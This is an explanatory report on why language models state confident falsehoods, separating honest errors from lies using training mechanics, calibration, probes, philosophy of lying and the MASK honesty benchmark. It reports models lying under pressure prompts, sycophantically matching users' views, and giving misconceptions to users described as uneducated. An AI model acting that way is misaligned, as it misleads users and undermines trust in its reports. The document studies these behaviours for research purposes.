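# Honest errors in AI models: how biased training data produce confident falsehoods that instructions not to lie leave in place

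## How a language model learns and states an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of the models' false statements are honest errors, which means they match what the model treats as true. Many honest errors come from bias in the training text, meaning that the writing the model learned from is consistently wrong or silent on certain subjects.

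Suppose someone asks a model whether a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the model answers yes. The answer is false, since the wall is very long but only a few metres wide. The words alone do not settle what went wrong. Perhaps the model treats the claim as false everywhere else, for example when it calculates how wide an object must be to be visible from that far away, and answered yes only because the user seemed fond of the idea. That would be a lie, roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will take it as true. Or perhaps the model gives the same answer in every setting and builds the claim into its calculations too, in which case it has made an honest error. (A model's "belief", in this functional sense, is whatever it treats as true across questions, tasks and reasoning when nothing pushes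 it to say otherwise. The word carries no claim about consciousness.)

If the model lied, it already has the right answer, and an instruction to be honest or further training in honesty may bring it out. If the model made an honest error, it could follow that instruction perfectly and still give the same answer. Someone would have to notice the mistake, then either change what the model treats as true or give it a reliable source to consult.

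### Pretraining, post-training and the system prompt

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes text from the web, books, code and documents. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the text the model processes; for Claude, one token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

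The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for one given 0.5, and 4.6 for one given 0.01. It does not depend on whether the text is true. The total penalty is lowest for the model whose probabilities match the text, including the text's factual errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

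Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert shows how two models completed the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both gave George W. Bush, but in different forms. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling in a list. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the second stage of training, wrote two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

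The second stage, post-training, uses examples and rewards. Developers first train the model to reproduce good answers to many prompts. Next, a person (or, increasingly, another AI model) picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A larger gap between two scores means a higher estimated probability that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip the reward model because a program can check the final answer or run the tests.

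Researchers only partly understand how far post-training changes what a model treats as true, as opposed to how it talks. Lambert leans towards the view that models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training draws it out, but he leaves open whether today's much larger reinforcement learning runs also teach new abilities. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that come from the training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A false belief from pretraining may therefore survive post-training, and one has to test whether it did.

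Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model, but a company can still change the text that the model receives. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's message to give the model a role or rules of conduct. Companies also train models to rank instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme that gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A system prompt can therefore strongly affect behaviour, but it is still text that shifts the probabilities of what comes next in one conversation, and it does not change the parameters. UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of teaching slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that a good prompt teaches a model something that it keeps for the next session.

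### Sampling and temperature

To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers to the same question vary. The software divides each token's score *z* by the temperature *T* before computing the probabilities, which makes a token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% on the Great Wall question at *T* = 1, "yes" rises to about 99% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 75% at *T* = 2. At *T* = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the answer is "yes" every time,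 though Anthropic warns that outputs can vary slightly even then.

If "yes" is more likely than "no", changing the temperature does not reverse their order. University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) states, "Temperature doesn't change what the model knows." It shows a small model, Qwen3 14B, explaining the origin of the Japanese name Kannon at three temperatures. The wording changed, and one answer at the highest setting garbled a Sanskrit word, but the core of the explanation stayed correct. A wrong explanation would persist for the same reason. Users also cannot always adjust the setting. Pozo Ramos's *temperature*, a reference entry on the programming site Real Python, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

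### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean three different properties of an answer, and they often come apart.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability that it gives a particular answer, like the 90% for "yes" above. With multiple-choice questions, researchers who have access to the model's internals can read this probability directly. Free-form answers are harder, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled five responses to each prompt, grouped the ones that meant the same, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups, counting a narrow spread as high confidence.

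A model can also state its confidence when someone asks how sure it is, either as a number such as "80%" or as a phrase such as "highly likely". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers work on both. The model generates this statement by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, so the stated confidence is not guaranteed to match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

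Most readers judge how certain an answer is by how assured it sounds. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. An exact, unqualified statement sounds certain even if the model never claims to be certain and gave the answer a low probability.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well answer probability and stated confidence agree in 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight sets of questions with fixed answer options, the correlation between the two across questions averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This is partly because many models hardly vary the confidence they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters,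 when simply asked for a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. These are open models, many of them small, and the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. But they show that we cannot assume, without checking, that a model stating high confidence in an answer also gives that answer a high probability.

### Calibration

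Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions with 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if it gets 80 right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if it gets 60 right. Kalai and colleagues use the classic comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days forecast to have an 80% chance of rain.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by how many answers fall at each confidence level. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the error is 0.10. For stated confidence, Zhang and colleagues found an average error of 0.287 in post-trained models and 0.191 in base models. The error also depends on the language and on whether one measures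 stated confidence or answer probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that on a test of general knowledge in African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for answer probability, while in English the two were about equal.

Pretraining by itself tends to produce calibrated answer probabilities. Kalai and colleagues argue that if multiplying all of the model's high probabilities by some common factor brought them closer to the text, it would also reduce the training penalty, so training should already have made that change. Consistent with this, they reprint results showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But calibration in this argument means agreement with the training text, which their proof assumes is free of errors. Where the text is wrong, a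 model can match it closely and still be badly wrong about the facts.

A well-calibrated model can still make confident mistakes, because calibration describes a set of answers rather than each one. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. The ten wrong answers could all be popular misconceptions, each stated with 90% confidence.

### Random and systematic error

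If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams too high, five weighings of a bag of flour that weighs exactly 1,000 grams might give 1,047, 1,054, 1,049, 1,052 and 1,048 grams, which average 1,050. The scatter of a few grams around 1,050 is random error, and the constant 50 grams is systematic error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (1994), defines both using the average that would result from repeating the measurement infinitely many times. Random error is the difference between a single result and that average, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value.

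Averaging more weighings reduces the effect of the scatter. According to *Definitions of Measurement Uncertainty Terms*, a physics glossary from the University of North Carolina, the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If single readings vary by about 5 grams, the average of 100 varies by about half a gram. The cook now has a precise figure of 1,050 grams, but it is still wrong. The readings alone cannot reveal the offset, but the cook can find it by putting a certified 1,000-gram weight on the scale, which will display 1,050.

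Asking a model the same question repeatedly, like repeating a weighing, can reveal random error but not bias. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. The different dates show that the model was guessing, but averaging them, unlike averaging repeated weighings, would not give the right date. On the Great Wall question, the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, so about nine in ten attempts will give that false answer, and a majority vote will select it. Many wrong answers contain both kinds of error. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials; the correct count is 1. The answers varied, which is random error, but all of them were too high, so someone who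 had only those answers would have concluded that the count was 2 or 3.

### Probes and AUROC

Repetition cannot expose a systematic error, so researchers also look inside the model. As a model processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum, that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to predict the labels of new examples. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the labelled property, but the model may not use that information when it answers. For instance, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the one that governs the model's stated confidence.

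The usual score for a probe or other error detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to rate the right answer as more suspect.

An AUROC measures only how well a score separates the two groups that the researchers compared. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on small Llama and Qwen models scored above 0.98 at detecting errors that the experimenters had inserted into the text. Probes at the same layer scored between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level, at predicting whether such an error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. For the same reason, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) computes separate scores for wrong answers that a model repeats every time and wrong answers that change between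 attempts. It also tests probes on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on, in case they learned only the quirks of one dataset.

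## The difference between a lie and an honest error

Calling a false answer a lie makes a claim about what the speaker believed and intended. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person while believing the statement to be false and intending that person to believe it to be true. By this definition, a speaker who fails to meet any one of the four conditions has not lied.

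To lie, a speaker has to make a statement, in words or in other conventional signs such as a nod in reply to a question. Silence is normally not a statement, so this definition excludes lies of omission. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring deceives people without lying to them, because wearing a ring is not a statement either.

To lie, a speaker has to believe that the statement is false, whether or not it is. In Mahon's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George is not lying if he believes what he says. The condition also excludes people who mislead by telling the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

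A lie must be addressed to someone the speaker believes can understand it. If two criminals know that the FBI is listening to their call and mention a false pick-up time to mislead it, they deceive the FBI but do not lie to it, because they are talking to each other.

Finally, the speaker has to intend the listener to believe the statement. Novelists, actors and people making ironic remarks usually do not intend this. The lie does not have to work, so a girl who falsely says she got no homework today has lied even if nobody believes her.

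Philosophers dispute all four conditions, especially the intention to deceive. To many of them, a witness seems to be lying if he gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, even if he doesn't expect anyone to believe him. Others would count a statement as a lie if the speaker merely does not believe it to be true. These disputes matter for some of the harder cases below, but under almost all of the rival definitions, George is not lying, since he believes what he says and wants Hillary to believe it too.

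### Sincerity and accuracy

Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, divides truthfulness into two virtues. Accuracy is doing one's best to acquire true beliefs, and Sincerity is saying what one believes. He thinks academics earn their authority by having both: "they take care, and they do not lie." His definition of a lie is close to Mahon's, but he asks more of a sincere person than not lying. For example, a woman who has been reading your post tells you, "Someone has been opening your mail." This is true, but you will naturally conclude that someone else did it.

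Accuracy in Williams's sense is a matter of care, and careful people can still be wrong. In his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn gives the example of a man caught holding a smoking gun over a corpse. The man may not have fired it, so someone who weighs the evidence responsibly could reach a false conclusion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*, another review of the book, describes a man who shouts a warning about a bear whenever an enemy approaches in a bear costume. He is sincere, and his experience has always supported the belief, but there is no bear. Researchers who test language models use "accuracy" more simply, to mean whether a belief is true, however the model came by it. This report uses the word in that sense from here on.

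McGinn also describes a cigarette company executive who may know the evidence that cigarettes are harmful and deny it, or may have wishfully ignored the evidence and sincerely believe that cigarettes are harmless. The public would hear the same sentence either way. A speaker's belief can be true or false and their statement sincere or insincere, which gives four combinations, shown here for the claim that a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China.

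| | Sincere statement | Insincere statement |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | A geographer who knows that the wall is too narrow to see says so. The statement is true. | A tour guide who knows the same thing tells visitors that the wall is visible. The statement is a lie, and false. |
| **False belief** | A teacher who learned the myth at school passes it on to a class. The statement is an honest error. | A pupil who believes the myth tells a rival in a quiz that the wall is not visible, hoping the rival will lose. The statement is a lie, and true. |

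Mahon takes his example of a true lie from a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre. Fascist guards question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, tells them Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

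On a yes-or-no question, anyone who contradicts a false belief says something true. The pupil in the table does this, and would change a right answer to a wrong one by being honest. On a question with many possible answers, a lie about a false belief can also be false. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so a speaker who believes it was 20% and says 5% has a false belief and also makes a false statement. To tell whether a speaker was honest, one therefore has to find out what the speaker believes as well as whether the statement is true.

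### MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of this distinction for language models. They argue that many tests advertised as measuring honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model looks more honest just because it knows more. Their test, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and withheld 500 to check whether developers had tuned models to the public ones.

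Each example is about a proposition with one part left open, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times in neutral terms, with a system prompt that says only that it is a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, they record that it has no belief. They also give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic task, such as writing a press statement, in which a falsehood would serve some purpose. A second language model, the judge, reads each response and records how it fills in the open part of the proposition.

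A program then checks whether the statement made under pressure contradicts the model's belief, which counts as a lie, and whether the belief contradicts the facts, which counts as an inaccuracy. A response that avoids the question counts as an evasion, not a lie. If a model wrongly says that the poverty rate was below 5%, both when asked neutrally and in the press statement, MASK scores it as honest and inaccurate, which is an honest error.

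People wrote the pressure prompts because earlier attempts to generate them automatically gave poor and repetitive results. Some prompts put the model in a situation where a widely known fact is inconvenient. Others give it a fact in private and encourage it to tell the user something else. These need no belief questions, since the fact is in the prompt. The remaining prompts ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. The researchers left out obvious fiction, matters of opinion, and prompts that present "new evidence" for a false claim. Such evidence might change what the model believes, and then the statement would not be a lie.

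Their full results cover 32 models. The table below gives a selection, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Accurate belief | Honest under pressure | Lie | Evasion or no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% |
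| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy and the highest share of plainly honest answers, but it still lied in about a quarter of the examples. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it behaves under pressure. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any of the ten answers was one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose to 42.1% and GPT-4o's to 63.0%.

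### Larger models know more but are not more honest

Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computation tended to know more but also to lie more often. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The rank correlation between training computation and accuracy was 0.873. The correlation between training computation and the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie, was −0.599.

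Part of the second result comes from the way the score works. A model cannot lie about a proposition if it has no consistent belief about it, and the smallest models often have none. Qwen2.5 0.5B gets an honesty score of 84.6% although it gave a plainly honest answer in only 15.9% of the examples. When Ren and colleagues recalculated the correlation without the examples where a model had no belief, it stayed negative but became weaker, and on the measure with ten runs it disappeared. The Qwen2.5 figures are consistent with a real effect in that family. Of the examples where the model either told the truth as it saw it or lied, the honest share fell from 51% at 0.5 billion parameters to 43% at 7 billion and 32% at 72 billion. There is good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

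The researchers attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design decisions and later training, and newer results fit that explanation. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for Code World Model and most of the models compared with it, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of MASK on 12 models that also process images, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a way to raise the score of a finished model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with honesty. The method raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6%, which is close to the 55.1% that Ren and colleagues' own figures imply, to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known facts and facts given in the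 prompt, and smaller on made-up statistics. Scores from different teams are not always comparable, though, because some teams change the procedure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, covers a version that ends by asking the model whether it lied.

### How far to trust the MASK labels

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check their automatic scoring, and the two sets of labels agreed on 86.4%. They also followed each of GPT-4o's answers to the pressure prompts with a question meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned persona. GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases scored as honest or a lie.

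Neither check establishes that the model intends to deceive. The researchers assume this intention and do not measure it. They say they built it into the examples by choosing situations in which the text could plausibly mislead someone. In some examples, the model speaks directly to the person it would mislead. In others, it drafts disinformation for a user who asked for it and knows what it is. Under Mahon's definition, that user is not deceived, and the model is closer to an accomplice than to a liar. A MASK "lie" is best read as a clear contradiction between what a model states and what it treats as true.

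The accuracy figures have a more serious weakness as a measure of honest errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the reference answers, and a person looked up the answer only when the two models disagreed. The lead authors reviewed nearly all the examples, but if both models shared a misconception and the reviewers missed it, the benchmark would treat it as fact and credit any model that shared it with an accurate belief. The full results also combine false beliefs with missing ones, so the 17.8% of examples on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not accurate is only an upper limit on its honest errors.

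### Guesses stated as facts

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, as described earlier, it had no stable belief about the date, so its answers were not honest errors. Whether they were lies depends on the definition. Under the traditional definition they were not, because a liar has to believe the statement is false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the view that thinking the statement is probably false is enough, and a person who picks one date out of 365 must think it is probably wrong. Another view in the same entry is that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no opinion on whether it is true.

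MASK classifies such cases as "no belief" and does not count them as lies. That seems right for the date itself. But the researchers had told the model to answer only if it knew, so giving an exact date without qualification also misleadingly implied that it did. This is the same kind of deception as the remark about the opened mail.

### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Taggart (2014), in *The bullshitter vs. the philosopher*, uses Williams's terms to say that the bullshitter disregards both sincerity and accuracy. A liar, by contrast, must keep track of what he believes in order to say something else.

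The term seems to fit language models well, because the penalty in pretraining does not depend on whether the text is true. But this fact about training does not settle how the finished model behaves. If a model's answers depended only on what suited the occasion, its answer about the poverty rate would change from one setting to the next. On many questions, however, capable models give the same answer whether they are asked directly or indirectly, and that answer is usually correct.

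A model under pressure to continue a draft full of false claims may add another simply because it fits the draft. MASK labels this a lie if the claim contradicts the model's belief, but it cannot distinguish a model trying to mislead the reader from one just completing the draft. An honest error differs from both because the model makes the same false claim even when nothing in the situation encourages it.

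### Telling users what they want to hear

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Researchers gave models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question without stating the user's opinion on it. The models tended to voice the opinion expected of such a person, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat.

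One can tell whether a false factual claim is flattery or an honest error by asking the question again in a new conversation, with no hint of what the user thinks. If the model still makes the claim, training it to stand up to users will not remove the error.

The user may also have offered an argument or supposed evidence. A person who changes their mind because of bad evidence is mistaken, not dishonest, and a model may likewise treat the user's claim as true for the rest of the conversation. Testing this requires asking related questions in the same conversation and checking whether the claim affects the answers.

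### Playing a role

An actor who says on stage that he is dying does not lie, because he does not intend the audience to believe him. A model likewise does not lie when a novelist asks it for a character who swears that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But a statement made in a role can deceive a reader who does not know about the role. If a company sets up a model as its spokesman and tells it to deny a product defect, the denial can deceive a customer who asks about the defect, just as a human spokesman's would.

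Some researchers describe everything a language model says as role-play. They argue that a model can play an academic or a sports fan, as the prompt requires, without believing what it says in either role. Park and colleagues reply that this changes little in practice, because a model can still adopt a deceptive role, sometimes unexpectedly. To identify an honest error, it helps to check whether the model makes the false claim in one role or in all of them. If it says as a sports fan that the Great Wall of China is visible from space but denies this as an academic, it has the correct answer available. If it repeats the myth in every role, including as the plain assistant with no persona, there is much better reason to call the myth its belief.

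### When a probe and an answer disagree

One way to try to settle such cases is to look inside the model. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the question "Is Sting a police officer?" A model gave a high probability to "yes" (Sting was the singer of a band called The Police), but a probe trained on the model's activations classified "no" as more likely. Earlier studies had found that probes are slightly more reliable than models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models knew the truth and lied.

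Liu and colleagues tested that conclusion on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three datasets: general yes-or-no questions taken from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true or false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They compared the probability each model gave to the possible answers with the probability from a linear probe, and sorted the disagreements into three classes.

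- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. The activations contain no clear correct answer for the model to hide.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confident and right, and the model is confident and wrong. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. In their view such a disagreement is necessary for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another, but it is not sufficient.
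- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in all six combinations of model and question set. With GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% against the model's 61.8% on BoolQ, 88.6% against 84.1% on SciQ, and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK, where guessing gives about 50%. Much of the advantage came from better calibration. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions between them were rare. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also produced many in which the probe was wrong. Averaging the two probabilities, with weights chosen on separate questions, beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations, so the probe must have missed some of the information in the model.

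The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. They used only one prompt wording and think better wordings would probably change the CREAK results considerably. Both models are very weak by current standards, so the proportions may be quite different today. But a disagreement between a probe and an answer can arise in all of these ways, and it does not by itself show that a model lied. An honest error should produce no such disagreement, as long as the probe tracks what the model treats as true. Whether models often have correct knowledge that they do not state is a separate question, which comes up again with instructions not to lie.

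### The objection that models have no beliefs

The distinction between a lie and an honest error fails if language models have no beliefs, because a lie contradicts the speaker's belief and an honest error expresses a false one. The best-known argument that models have no beliefs comes from Emily Bender and co-authors. As Park and colleagues summarise it, meaning depends on a connection to the physical world, and language models learn only from text, so they are "stochastic parrots" that predict the next word without understanding it. Some philosophers of mind have a different doubt, because they think a belief requires an internal representation that has a meaning, causes behaviour and largely follows the generalisations we ordinarily use to explain what people do. Complex behaviour alone does not prove that a system has such representations.

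Park and colleagues reply with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, not by what the system is made of. For example, octopuses and people both feel pain, though their brains are very different. On one version of the theory, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Answering questions is a complex kind of behaviour, though critics may say that models do not act, and attributing beliefs and goals to a model can help predict that behaviour.

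Ren and colleagues use a more limited notion of belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so, and will also send someone in the south of France to Paris if they ask for directions to the capital. The researchers found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often. They also cite research in which a model trained on the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board.

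None of this proves that models have beliefs in the full human sense, but the distinction between lies and honest errors doesn't require that. Some false statements disappear when the researcher asks neutrally, while others turn up in every setting and in answers to related questions. That difference needs an explanation, and the two patterns call for different remedies, whether or not we use the word "belief".

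The objection is stronger against the claim that models lie than against the claim that they make honest errors. An honest error requires only something that functions as a belief, while a lie also requires an intention about what another person will come to believe, and MASK does not test for that intention. The objection also holds wherever a model's answers are inconsistent. Many of the smallest models answer inconsistently, so they make few honest errors in this sense. Three direct questions and two indirect ones are also a fairly shallow test of belief, and experiments that deliberately plant a false belief test it considerably more thoroughly.

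### The objection that imitation is deception

Park and colleagues also challenge the distinction by counting some honest errors as deception. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The definition deliberately leaves out what the system believes. One of their examples is the false claim that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis, which models had picked up from human writing. An honest inquirer aims at the truth, they argue, whereas a language model aims to predict how a text will continue. When that aim leads it to repeat misconceptions, it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which meets their definition. They accept that some readers will disagree, because the system may not "know" that it is causing false beliefs, but they consider the risks similar enough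 to treat the cases together.

Errors learned from biased training data are not random accidents, and they leave the user as misinformed as a lie would. That may be what matters to a regulator measuring how much false information a product spreads. But a definition of deception that includes these errors also covers many people we would not call deceivers. Suppose a student who wants good marks learns a mistake from a textbook, believes it and repeats it to a friend. The student's learning served an aim other than truth and predictably led to a false belief in someone else, but most of us would blame the textbook.

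The broad definition also causes a practical problem. Park and colleagues suggest that "AI lie detectors", which compare what a system says with its internal representation of the truth, could help against the kinds of deception they describe, including imitation. But if a model has wrongly learned that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and says so, its statement matches its internal representation, and the detector would miss the error.

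Imitation sometimes leads a model to give a false answer when it has the right one. Park and colleagues report an experiment in which models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the user's profile described a "very uneducated" person than when it described a "very educated" one. If a model gives the educated user the right answer and the other user the myth, a lie detector might catch the difference between the answer it has and the one it gives. If both users get the myth, someone has to check the answer against a source outside the model to find the error.

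## How training data lead a model to a confident falsehood

A model can learn a false belief even if its training works exactly as intended. Suppose 100 texts in the training data discuss whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 80 of them say yes. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the reliable texts from the others. If it gives "yes" the probability *q*, its average penalty over the 100 texts, which researchers call the loss, is

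*L*(*q*) = −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

A model that leaned towards the truth, with *q* = 0.2, would have a loss of 1.33, and an undecided model, with *q* = 0.5, would have a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest where its derivative, −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero. This gives 0.2*q* = 0.8(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.8, where the loss is 0.50. The loss then rises to 0.93 at *q* = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model to believe the myth as strongly as the texts support it, and more text with the same mixture would not help.

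Over many questions like this one, the model would be perfectly calibrated to its training text, but every answer it gave an 80% probability would be false.

The way the software picks an answer can make the false one more frequent. At temperature 1 the model gives the false answer 80% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the software in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model gives the false answer 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, of the time. At temperature 0 the model is wrong every time, and would be even if only 51 of the 100 texts contained the myth. The model probably also states the myth flatly because it imitates people who repeat it, and they rarely express doubt.

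In practice, texts differ in ways that a model can detect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles whose events annotators had labelled as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Of the events labelled true or false, about 2.1% were labelled false, but two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is indirect evidence about misinformation, because the label may only mean that the article reports that something did not happen. Still, if falsehoods cluster, a model can reduce its loss by tracking what kind of text it is processing.

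Suppose 75 of the 100 Great Wall texts are forum posts, 73 of which repeat the myth, and the other 25 are reference works, 7 of which repeat it. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart will give "yes" a probability of 97% in a forum and 28% in a reference work, which lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.24. This model favors the right answer in reference works, so its mistake in forums is not a stable belief. An honest error is most likely when reliable-looking texts also repeat the myth.

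### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

False texts mislead a model most when they give the same wrong answer. If the 80 wrong texts each gave a different answer, the correct answer would appear in 20% of the texts and each wrong one in 1%, so a model that picked the most likely answer would always be right.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth beyond this effect. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave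 that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random slips, so it favoured the truth somewhat. It scored 48.8% against the consistent false rule, or 49.3% when the solutions had the same length, which is close to no preference. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favour the truth in either version, although the measure underrates small models because they give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training.

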